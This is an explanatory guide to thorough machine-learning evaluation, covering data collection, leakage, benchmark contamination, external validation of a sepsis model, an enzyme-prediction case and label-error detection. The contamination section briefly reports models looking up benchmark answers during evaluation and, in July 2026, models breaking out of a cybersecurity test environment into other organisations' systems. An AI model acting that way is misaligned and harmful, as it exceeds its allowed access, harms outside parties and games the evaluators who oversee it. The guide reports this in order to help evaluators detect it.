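# How to evaluate a deep learning model thoroughly: data quality, failure search and bias audits

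## What a test score shows and what it leaves out

Evaluating a machine learning model means estimating how well it will do on inputs that nobody has tried on it yet. Developers usually set aside some examples with known answers, run the trained model on them and report the share it gets right. Even when calculated correctly, this score can hide serious problems. The answer key may contain errors, some test items may have appeared in the training data, and the model may fail nearly always on certain kinds of input or make more errors on some groups of people than on others. A thorough evaluation looks for each of these problems directly. The same methods, with some adaptation, work for image classifiers, medical models and language models.

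### How developers train and score a model

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. To train a model that sorts chest X-rays, developers collect X-rays and label each one with a recorded answer, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". They score the model's output against these labels, though the radiologist who wrote a label may have been wrong. The training program runs a batch of images through the model, computes a penalty for the mismatch between outputs and labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this many thousands of times.

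A large model can memorise its training examples, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore split their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, and the validation set to make other choices, such as which of several designs to keep or how high the model's output must be before it counts as a "yes". When they pick the best of many options on one set of examples, the winner's score there tends to be too high, because part of its lead is luck on those examples. For this reason, they keep the test set out of both the training and these choices and, ideally, use it only once, at the end.

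The simplest score is accuracy, the number of correct outputs divided by the number of test cases. It is an estimate from a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different figure. Suppose the model's true accuracy is p. Each test case then counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

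standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Because p is unknown, evaluators use the measured accuracy in its place. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals computed this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. For a model that scores 95% on 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points and the interval runs from 94.6% to 95.4%. With 100 cases, it would run from 90.7% to 99.3%. The formula fails for very small samples and for scores close to 0 or 100%. For example, a model that gets three out of three cases right has a calculated standard error of zero, even though three cases leave its true accuracy very uncertain.

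A confidence interval around a test score assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the cases the model will be used on. Ten X-rays of one patient are not independent, so counting them as ten cases makes the interval too narrow. If the test cases come from a different population, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs on that population, but not of how it will perform in use.

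### What an average hides

The model with 95% accuracy on 10,000 cases could be right 97.9% of the time on one group of 9,500 cases and 40% of the time on the other 500.

(9,500 × 0.979 + 500 × 0.40) / 10,000 ≈ (9,300 + 200) / 10,000 = 95%

The model is wrong on six in ten cases from the smaller group. This has little effect on overall accuracy, because a group that makes up 5% of the test set can change the average by at most 5 points. Even if the model failed on all 500 of the group's cases, overall accuracy would still be 93%.

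In *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes a speech recogniser that scores well on average but badly on British speakers, because few of them appear in the training and test sets. The product then becomes popular in Britain. With the numbers above, a rise in the smaller group's share from 5% to 50% would lower overall accuracy to 69%, even if the model stayed the same. Ng adds that some cases matter more than others. People forgive a search engine for a mediocre apple pie recipe, but someone who types "youtube" wants one particular site, and average accuracy gives both queries the same weight.

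The remedy is to report results for each slice, a set of examples that share a feature, alongside the overall figure. Each slice has fewer examples than the full test set, so its results are less precise. With 500 cases, the 40% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, small enough to distinguish it from 97.9%. With 20 cases, the margin would be about 21 points. Evaluating rare groups therefore often requires collecting test data specifically for them.

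### The parts of a complete evaluation

Each part of a full evaluation answers its own question.

- **Collecting data:** do the test cases resemble the ones the model will meet in use, and are they new to it?
- **Checking labels and graders:** are the recorded answers right? And does the grader, which is whatever decides that an output is correct (an answer key, a set of software tests, a person, another model), accept good outputs and reject bad ones?
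- **Searching for failures:** on which inputs does the model go wrong, and do those failures share a cause?
- **Comparing groups:** does the model make more errors, or different ones, for some groups of people than for others?

It makes some sense to check the labels before searching for failures, because a wrong label makes a correct output look like a failure. Anyone who searches first will end up investigating some label errors as if they were the model's mistakes.

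### A worked case: predicting what enzymes do

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. Biologists record what each one does with an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code that runs from one of seven broad reaction types down to, usually, the exact substance the enzyme acts on. Determining an enzyme's function in the laboratory is slow, so a model that could predict it from the protein's sequence would be useful. Kim, Kim and colleagues built such a model, DeepECtransformer, and described it in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (2023). They took sequences from UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, removed duplicates, and dropped every EC number with fewer than 100 examples, which left 22,477,695 enzymes covering 2,802 EC numbers. They randomly assigned 80% of these to the training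 set and 10% each to the validation and test sets. They used the validation set to choose, for each EC number, the output score above which the model would assign it.

A protein can have several EC numbers, so accuracy is a poor measure. Kim and colleagues instead used precision (the share of assigned numbers that are correct), recall (the share of correct numbers that the model assigns) and F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On about two million test sequences, precision was 0.971, recall 0.952 and F1 0.961. By the formula above, the standard error of that recall is roughly 0.015 percentage points, so sampling error is negligible.

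Those figures pool all the predictions, so common enzymes dominate them. Kim and colleagues also calculated F1 separately for each EC number and reported an average of 0.809. The model did worse on EC numbers with fewer training examples, which the pooled figures obscure.

Kim and colleagues then applied the model to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, in which about 1,600 genes still lack good experimental evidence of what they do. The model assigned EC numbers to 464 of the proteins. The team tested three of these in the laboratory, one from each of three broad reaction types, chosen at random from a shortlist of proteins likely to dissolve well. All three catalysed the predicted reaction. The engineering webzine of the team's university (KAIST, 2025) described the 464 as enzymes the researchers had discovered.

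Three successes in three trials are weak support for 464 predictions. If only 37% of the predictions were correct, three chosen at random would still all be correct about one time in twenty.

One of the three was a protein called YciO, which the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied more than a decade earlier. According to *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025), she knew the prediction was wrong and went on to look at the rest. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared 453 of the predictions, one by one, with databases and the published literature.

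| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but vaguer than what UniProt listed | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 | 9% |
| In conflict with published evidence | 119 | 26% |
| Implausible repetition of one EC number | 126 | 28% |

Thomas quotes slightly different counts from an earlier preprint, with 135 predictions already in the database and 148 repetitions. In both versions, one team made the judgements by hand, but a very large share of them would have to be wrong for the 464 to look like discoveries.

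Of the 136 predictions, 121 had the identical EC number in UniProt, and 87% of those entries were already in the release from which Kim and colleagues drew their training data. This data collection fault is a form of leakage, in which training includes information that the model would not have in real use. Looking up each protein in that release would have exposed it.

Closer attention to the data would also have raised doubts about the random split, which fills the test set with close relatives of the training enzymes. The *E. coli* proteins were unknown partly because they resemble few proteins that biologists have characterised. In *Interpretable Enzyme Function Prediction via Residue-Level Detection*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) report that their own model had an F1 of 0.969 on random splits. On 392 enzymes that entered the database after the training data, its precision was 0.59 and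 its recall 0.61, and DeepECtransformer did worse. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which the researchers withheld a whole subclass of enzymes from training and had their classifier predict only the broad reaction type. It was right 47.7% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing. Some of the models' ability therefore carries over to unfamiliar enzymes, but far less than a reader would expect from a score of 0.96.

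Counting how often each EC number appears among the outputs is an easy way to search for failures, since it needs no labels, and it would have caught these repetitions. The model had labeled twelve of the proteins histidine kinases. None resembles the known histidine kinase families, and experiments have shown that eight have other functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the model outputs labels that were frequent in training when the sequence provides no useful information. They estimated how much each position in a sequence had contributed to the output. A few positions stood out in correct predictions, often ones known to matter for the chemistry, but hardly any did in wrong predictions.

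**Conflicts with published evidence** also call for a search for failures, but this search needs a biologist. The model labelled the *E. coli* protein YjhQ a mycothiol synthase, but *E. coli* does not make mycothiol. In 42 of the 119 cases, the error involved paralogs, proteins that descend from a duplicated gene and still look alike but now do different jobs. Scoring these families separately would have shown the weakness before anyone applied the model to unknown proteins. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between groups of patients or borrowers.

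For YciO, the problem was the test used to check the prediction, a test-tube assay. Kim and colleagues counted the result as a confirmation because YciO's activity exceeded the published range for an enzyme of the predicted type from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues instead compared YciO with TsaC, the enzyme that does this job in *E. coli* itself. At the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions, TsaC works about 20,000 times faster. Thomas recounts stronger evidence from living cells. *E. coli* still needs the TsaC gene even when it makes extra YciO, so YciO cannot be doing TsaC's work. Its faint activity may be left over from a common ancestor.

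Kim and colleagues presented the three tests as evidence that their model can discover unknown metabolic functions, but the assay was too lenient to support that claim. The original result could be defended only in the narrow sense that an EC number describes a reaction, and YciO does catalyse that reaction weakly. Of the other two predictions, de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues upheld the one for YgfF and left the one for YjdM undecided. The model's output scores, which were 0.91 for YciO, 0.63 for YgfF and 0.61 for YjdM, would not have helped to distinguish these cases.

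Kim and colleagues appear not to have published a reply or a correction. Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, reports that de Crécy-Lagard contacted them and the journal, *Nature Communications*, and that her team's critique was rejected several times before it was published. In a later review from the same laboratory, *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2025) repeat the test scores of 0.81 and 0.96 and concede that models do worse on enzyme classes with little data. They do not cite the critique, which was by then available as a preprint.

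## Collecting test data that represents real use

A test score measures how well a model performs on the population the test cases came from, so collecting test data starts with a written description of the cases the model will handle in use. The Epic Sepsis Model shows what that description has to cover. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which offers them the model. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals later switched it on.

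### Defining the use and choosing where to sample

The description should name the people, the places and the period. For the sepsis model, that means adults who come to any of those hundreds of hospitals while the model is running, a much wider population than the patients of three health systems some years earlier. The description should also state when the model produces its output and what the staff already know by then. A sepsis warning that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics is of little use, and a test that counts it as a success will overstate the model's value.

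It is safest to sample test data from real inputs, such as every patient admitted in a given month or a random selection of the requests that users send to a chatbot. Developers often use whatever data is easiest to get instead. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers compared scans of Covid-19 patients with an existing collection of chest scans from people without the disease. Many did not realise that the scans in that collection were of children. Their models appeared to detect Covid-19 but had learned to tell adults from children.

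Leaving out difficult cases also distorts the score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

### Oversampling rare cases

Suppose that 2% of a model's inputs are of a rare but dangerous kind. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them. An evaluator can instead draw 500 rare and 500 common cases, and then weight each kind by its share of real use:

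overall accuracy = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

Here W is a kind's share of real inputs and p is the model's accuracy on it. If the model is right on 96% of common cases and 60% of rare ones, its raw accuracy on this test set is 78%. The weighted figure is 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.60, or 95.3%. Its standard error is

√( W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where n is the number of test cases of each kind. This comes to 0.86 percentage points, against 0.67 for a random sample of the same size. In exchange for that small loss, the standard error for the rare cases falls from 11 points to 2.2. The weights have to come from real use, for instance from a random sample of the model's inputs.

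Precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, needs reweighting even more, because it depends on how common the condition is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model. At the University of Michigan, a threshold that flagged 60% of patients who developed sepsis also flagged 17% of those who did not. Only 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, so precision was 13%. In a test set where half the patients had sepsis, precision at the same threshold would be 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.17), or 78%.

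### Recording attributes and documenting the data

Evaluators can only compare groups on attributes that somebody recorded. For medical data, these usually include age, sex, race, hospital, date and type of equipment, plus an identifier that links all records of one patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, race was unknown for 8% of the encounters. The category "other" included Native American, Asian Indian, Middle Eastern and multiracial patients, so readers cannot compare these groups from the published figures. At MetroHealth, this category had only seven sepsis cases, too few for a useful comparison anyway.

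In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet has more than fifty questions and records the dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions, including whether the dataset is complete or a sample of a larger set, and whether it identifies groups such as gender or race. For a test set, it makes sense to add the sampling weights and the rule used to split the data.

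Datasheets take a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides full ones for three popular datasets and introduces a shorter format, the data brief, for its wider survey. Seedat and colleagues point out that datasheets describe a dataset after the fact, and offer a checklist to work through before building a model. A datasheet that gave the patients' ages could have prevented the Covid-19 mistake if the researchers had read it.

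### How leakage happens and how to split the data

Leakage inflates the score even on a representative sample. Its simplest form is a **duplicate**, the same example in both the training and the test set. Developers sometimes create duplicates themselves by copying rare cases to give them more weight in training. If they do this before splitting the data at random, copies of the same case end up in both sets. They should remove duplicates, then split the data, and only then copy rare cases within the training set.

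**Several records from one person** cause a similar problem, because a model can learn to recognise the person instead of the disease. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect on 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was 0.892 when recordings were split at random between training and test data, and 0.780 when all of a person's recordings had to be in the same set. The two tests also weighted patients and healthy people differently, so the split may not explain the whole drop.

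Their second comparison changed only the split. The task was to predict disease severity from 5,875 recordings of 42 patients. Splitting by patient lowered R², the share of the variation in severity the model explains, from 0.105 to −0.037. A negative value means the model did worse than guessing the average severity for every patient.

**Future information** leaks into the training data when developers randomly split data that has dates. A model meant to forecast civil wars might then train on records from 2005 and be tested on its "forecasts" for 2000. Developers can prevent this by training on data from before a cutoff date and testing on data from after it.

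Some inputs are proxies for the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Splitting the data differently can't fix this, because the drug information is in both the training and the test data. Someone who knows the field has to check whether each input would be available, and still informative, when the model makes its prediction. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had a similar weakness, because its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order when they already suspect an infection.

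Leakage can also occur before the split, while developers choose which inputs to use. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had 22,277 measurements of gene activity in the blood of each of 59 people. With so many measurements and so few people, some will match the diagnoses by chance. When the researchers picked the best-matching measurements using all 59 diagnoses and then split the data, the AUROC was 0.998. When they picked them using the training data alone, it was 0.711. Choosing measurements by how much they varied, without looking at the diagnoses, did not inflate the AUROC.

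The right way to split the data depends on what developers want to claim about the model. Splitting by patient tests how a model does on new patients from the same hospitals. To claim that it will work at other hospitals, developers have to keep whole hospitals out of training. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that did not generalize from one hospital to another because the hospitals produced their X-rays slightly differently. Evaluators can combine these methods, for example by testing on later patients at hospitals kept out of training. The enzyme model described earlier needed a split by protein family.

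### How widespread leakage is in science

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in machine-learning research from 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers.

These totals count only known cases, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all papers is affected. Researchers are more likely to write such a review where they already suspect problems. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some errors. The share affected also varies widely, from 18 of 122 papers in a review of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in a review of legal research.

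Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars and found four papers reporting that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage. After correction, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. None of the errors was visible from reading the papers, so they proposed a form with 21 questions on which scientists explain why their results are free of leakage. The form depends on honest answers, and others can verify them only if they can rerun the analysis.

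*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) discusses a public dataset of blood cell images used to detect leukaemia. Entrants in the original competition had modest scores, while later papers reported nearly perfect ones. Part of the difference may be that the later researchers split the data by image instead of by patient.

### Testing language models for contamination

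Developers train language models on so much web text that they cannot easily keep public benchmarks out of the training data. Researchers use three main tests to check whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions.

**Text overlap** is the most direct check for test questions that appear in the training data. A program cuts each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and searches the training data for them. This requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret, and it misses reworded or translated questions.

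Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss, using Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They converted 1% of its initial training data and all of its later training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and looked for the texts closest to each test question. A judge model then decided whether a candidate was the same task in other words. They found such a "semantic duplicate" for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

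Their definition is broad enough to include training examples that pose a more general problem than the test question does. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which any programming course might cover. A model that has learned this from ordinary code has arguably just learned to program. Their experiments give stronger evidence of a problem. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they mixed in reworded questions at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000 examples, scores on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiments show what contamination could do to a benchmark, not how inflated the real MuSR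 scores are.

Finding a test question in the training data does not show how much it raised the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each had four possible answers, and nothing in the task revealed which was right. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the rest, then compared the two copies on every task. Having seen the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language, and the gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. These figures apply to arbitrary facts that a model can only memorise. On an ordinary benchmark, a strong model may solve most questions without having seen them, which leaves less room for a gain.

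**New questions written to match an old test** can reveal inflated scores without access to the training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics questions, in number of steps and size of answer. To check the match, they showed people four old questions and one new one and asked them to pick out the new one. People were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, which suggests contamination, but the best models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

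The reliability of a twin test depends on how closely the two sets of problems match. People solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in the same time, so the new set may have been a little easier, which would hide a small amount of contamination. The MuSR experiment shows a more serious limitation. Training on half the questions raised scores on both halves equally, so comparing the halves, as a twin test does, would not have revealed the contamination.

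The third option is to use **questions written after training**. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on new mathematics competitions within days of each event. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 questions than their 2025 results would predict, and one scored about 40% higher. The gap was much smaller for a less famous competition.

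New questions are not always original. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 already existed online in a similar form, though most of these were easy. A 30-question test also gives an imprecise score. By the formula in the previous section, a score of 90% has a standard error of 5.5 points.

None of the three tests reliably detects answers that a model finds while it is being evaluated. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes models that look up a benchmark on the web, and software tasks where the project's version history contains the solution. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key that way. Evaluators can cut off network access, remove old solutions and read the record of what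 the model did, but even these steps can fail if the model is capable of breaking out. For the same paper, two coders examined 41 model reports and evaluation papers, none of which covered all the forms of contamination the paper distinguishes.

### External validation: the Epic Sepsis Model

The most convincing way to find out whether a model works in new places is external validation, which means testing the finished model on cases from places its developers did not use. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

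Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case. The model also gave little help with cases that doctors had overlooked, flagging only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

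Epic replied, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

The change of hospital caused only part of the drop. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after treatment had begun. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. So the developer and the hospital described the intended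 use differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external tests gave AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, with the first version running silently alongside it. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Those figures are probably somewhat too high, because the analysis left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The researchers also identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, which the model's alerts may have prompted.

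Differences between hospitals remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught less than 60% of its cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

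## Finding wrong labels in test data

Wrong labels can make a test score misleading even if the test set resembles real use and contains nothing from the training data. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes can score higher. This matters little for a model with 70% accuracy, but at 95% there may be as many wrong labels as model errors.

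Checking every label takes a long time. ImageNet, for many years the standard benchmark for image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images. At a minute per image, one person would need more than 800 hours to check them all. Evaluators therefore use models to choose which labels people should check first.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used way to find wrong labels, which is to look for labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions.

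1. Split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them, and have it estimate the probability of each class for every example in the fourth. Repeat this until every example has probabilities from a model that never saw it. A model that had trained on the example might have memorised its wrong label.
2. Compute a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class on the examples labelled with it.
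3. Give each example a likely label, the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches several thresholds, take the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples in a table of given labels against likely labels, and scale each row up to the full number of examples with that given label. The cells where the two labels differ estimate the number of label errors.
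5. Rank the examples by margin, the probability of the given label minus that of the most probable other class. Send the lowest-ranked ones to human reviewers, as many as the estimated number of errors.

For example, a test set might contain ten chest X-rays, five labelled "pneumonia" and five labelled "healthy". For the pneumonia group, the model's probabilities of "pneumonia" are 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.05, so the threshold for "pneumonia" is their average, 0.55. For the healthy group, its probabilities of "healthy" are 0.98, 0.95, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.20, so the threshold for "healthy" is their average, 0.80.

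| Given label | Likely pneumonia | Likely healthy | Neither threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Two X-rays have suspect labels. One is labeled pneumonia but has a 0.05 probability of pneumonia and a 0.95 probability of being healthy. The other is labeled healthy but has only a 0.20 probability of being healthy. Scaling the first row from four X-rays to five turns its one suspected error into 1.25, which brings the estimated total to 2.25, or about two errors. The two suspect X-rays have the lowest margins, −0.90 and −0.60, so a radiologist would check those.

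This model tends to give low probabilities for pneumonia, even on X-rays labelled as such, so a slightly higher probability for "healthy" is weak evidence of a label error. The separate thresholds take this into account. A simpler rule that flags every X-ray whose most probable class differs from its label would include the one with 0.45 for pneumonia and 0.55 for healthy.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is reasonable for confusions between similar classes, since people are more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub", but less so for a blurred X-ray, which is hard for both the labeller and the model. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and a few others, the method finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat off. Real data do not meet these conditions,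 so people still have to check the labels it flags.

### Label errors in ten well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. The error rate averaged 3.3% across the test sets and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches).

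This average is a minimum, because the crowd workers saw only flagged examples. Experts rechecked about 1,900 ImageNet images, roughly half of them flagged, to look for missed errors. They found a problem with the label on 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of all ImageNet images were unflagged, ImageNet's estimated error rate rose from 6% to about 20%.

Much of that 20% comes from photographs that show objects from two ImageNet classes but are labelled with only one. If these count as correctly labelled, the same expert review implies an error rate of about 9%. Published error rates for one test set can therefore differ by a factor of two depending only on how these photographs are counted.

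### Why lists of failures fill up with label errors

A wrong label makes a correct output look like a failure, so a list of a model's failures will include label errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how common these errors are among the failures of 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's validation set. Another team had relabelled the whole set from scratch by drawing a box around every noticeable object, and Guo counted an original label as wrong if no box contained an object of that class. By this standard, 11.1% of all the labels are wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on the 1,892 images that every classifier failed on.

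Guo treats the classifiers as a screen that an image "survives" if every model gets it wrong. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. The formula follows from counting. Out of N images, Nπ have a wrong label and Nπc of those survive, while the total number of survivors is Nf.

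Here π is 11.1%, f is 3.8% and θ is 61%, so c is 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. For correctly labelled images, the same calculation gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%. About 1,160 of 5,550 wrongly labelled images survive, compared with 740 of 44,450 correctly labelled ones. Wrong labels rise from 11.1% of the full set to 61% of the survivors because they are about twelve times as likely to survive.

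An older relabelling puts the figures somewhat higher, at 15.7% wrong labels overall and 69% among the survivors. The two relabellings agree for 86% of images on whether the original label is right, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both show the sharp increase.

The effect also appears with one model instead of 66. A single ResNet-50, a common type of classifier, got about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those had wrong labels. The effect can also be large on a clean test set if the models are good. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images, only 0.8% of labels conflict with the majority of human votes. But the best models rarely fail on correctly labelled images there, and in one case 7 of the 13 images that a group of them all missed had wrong labels. As models improve, we should expect label errors to make up a growing share of their recorded failures.

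Evaluators need to check a model's failures before treating them as weaknesses of the model. Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed were correctly labelled and showed a single object, which is the kind of failure the search is meant to find. Most of the other correctly labelled images showed several objects.

Some model weaknesses remain after the labels are checked. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed, and those models were right 22% of the time. In both relabelings, 444 of the images showed the labelled class and nothing else. The 36 models were right on only 44% of these, so these images really are hard.

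Benchmark builders often keep only the examples that current models fail. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label. ImageNet-A also consists of images that models failed, but people then picked out the clear ones. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample of 200 images from ImageNet-A, no more than in ImageNet itself, but could not decide on 60 of them. Human selection seems to have reduced the number of wrong labels, although the two benchmarks also filtered images differently in other ways.

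### Using many models' answers to find wrong keys

Confident learning needs a fixed set of classes. Most language model benchmarks have none, since answer B to one question has nothing to do with answer B to the next. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, instead use the pattern of which models match the answer key on each question. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability:

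chance of matching the key = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

The floor is the chance that a very weak model, which may be guessing, matches the answer key, and the ceiling is that chance for a very strong model. The number k sets how quickly the chance changes with ability. On a hard question, strong models match a correct key more often than weak models do, but they match a wrong key less often.

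Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability from questions that behave normally. They then fit two curves to every question, one with a ceiling of 1 and one with a ceiling of 0, and flag the question if the second fits better. They measure fit by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the curve assigns to the observed results, averaged over the models. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

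Suppose five weak and five strong models answer a question, and only two of the weak ones match the answer key. The best-fitting curve with a ceiling of 1 stays flat at 20% across all ten models and rises only at abilities above theirs, for an average log-likelihood of −0.50 per model. A curve that drops from 40% for the weak models to 0% for the strong ones gets −0.34. The difference of 0.16 is positive, so this question goes to a reviewer.

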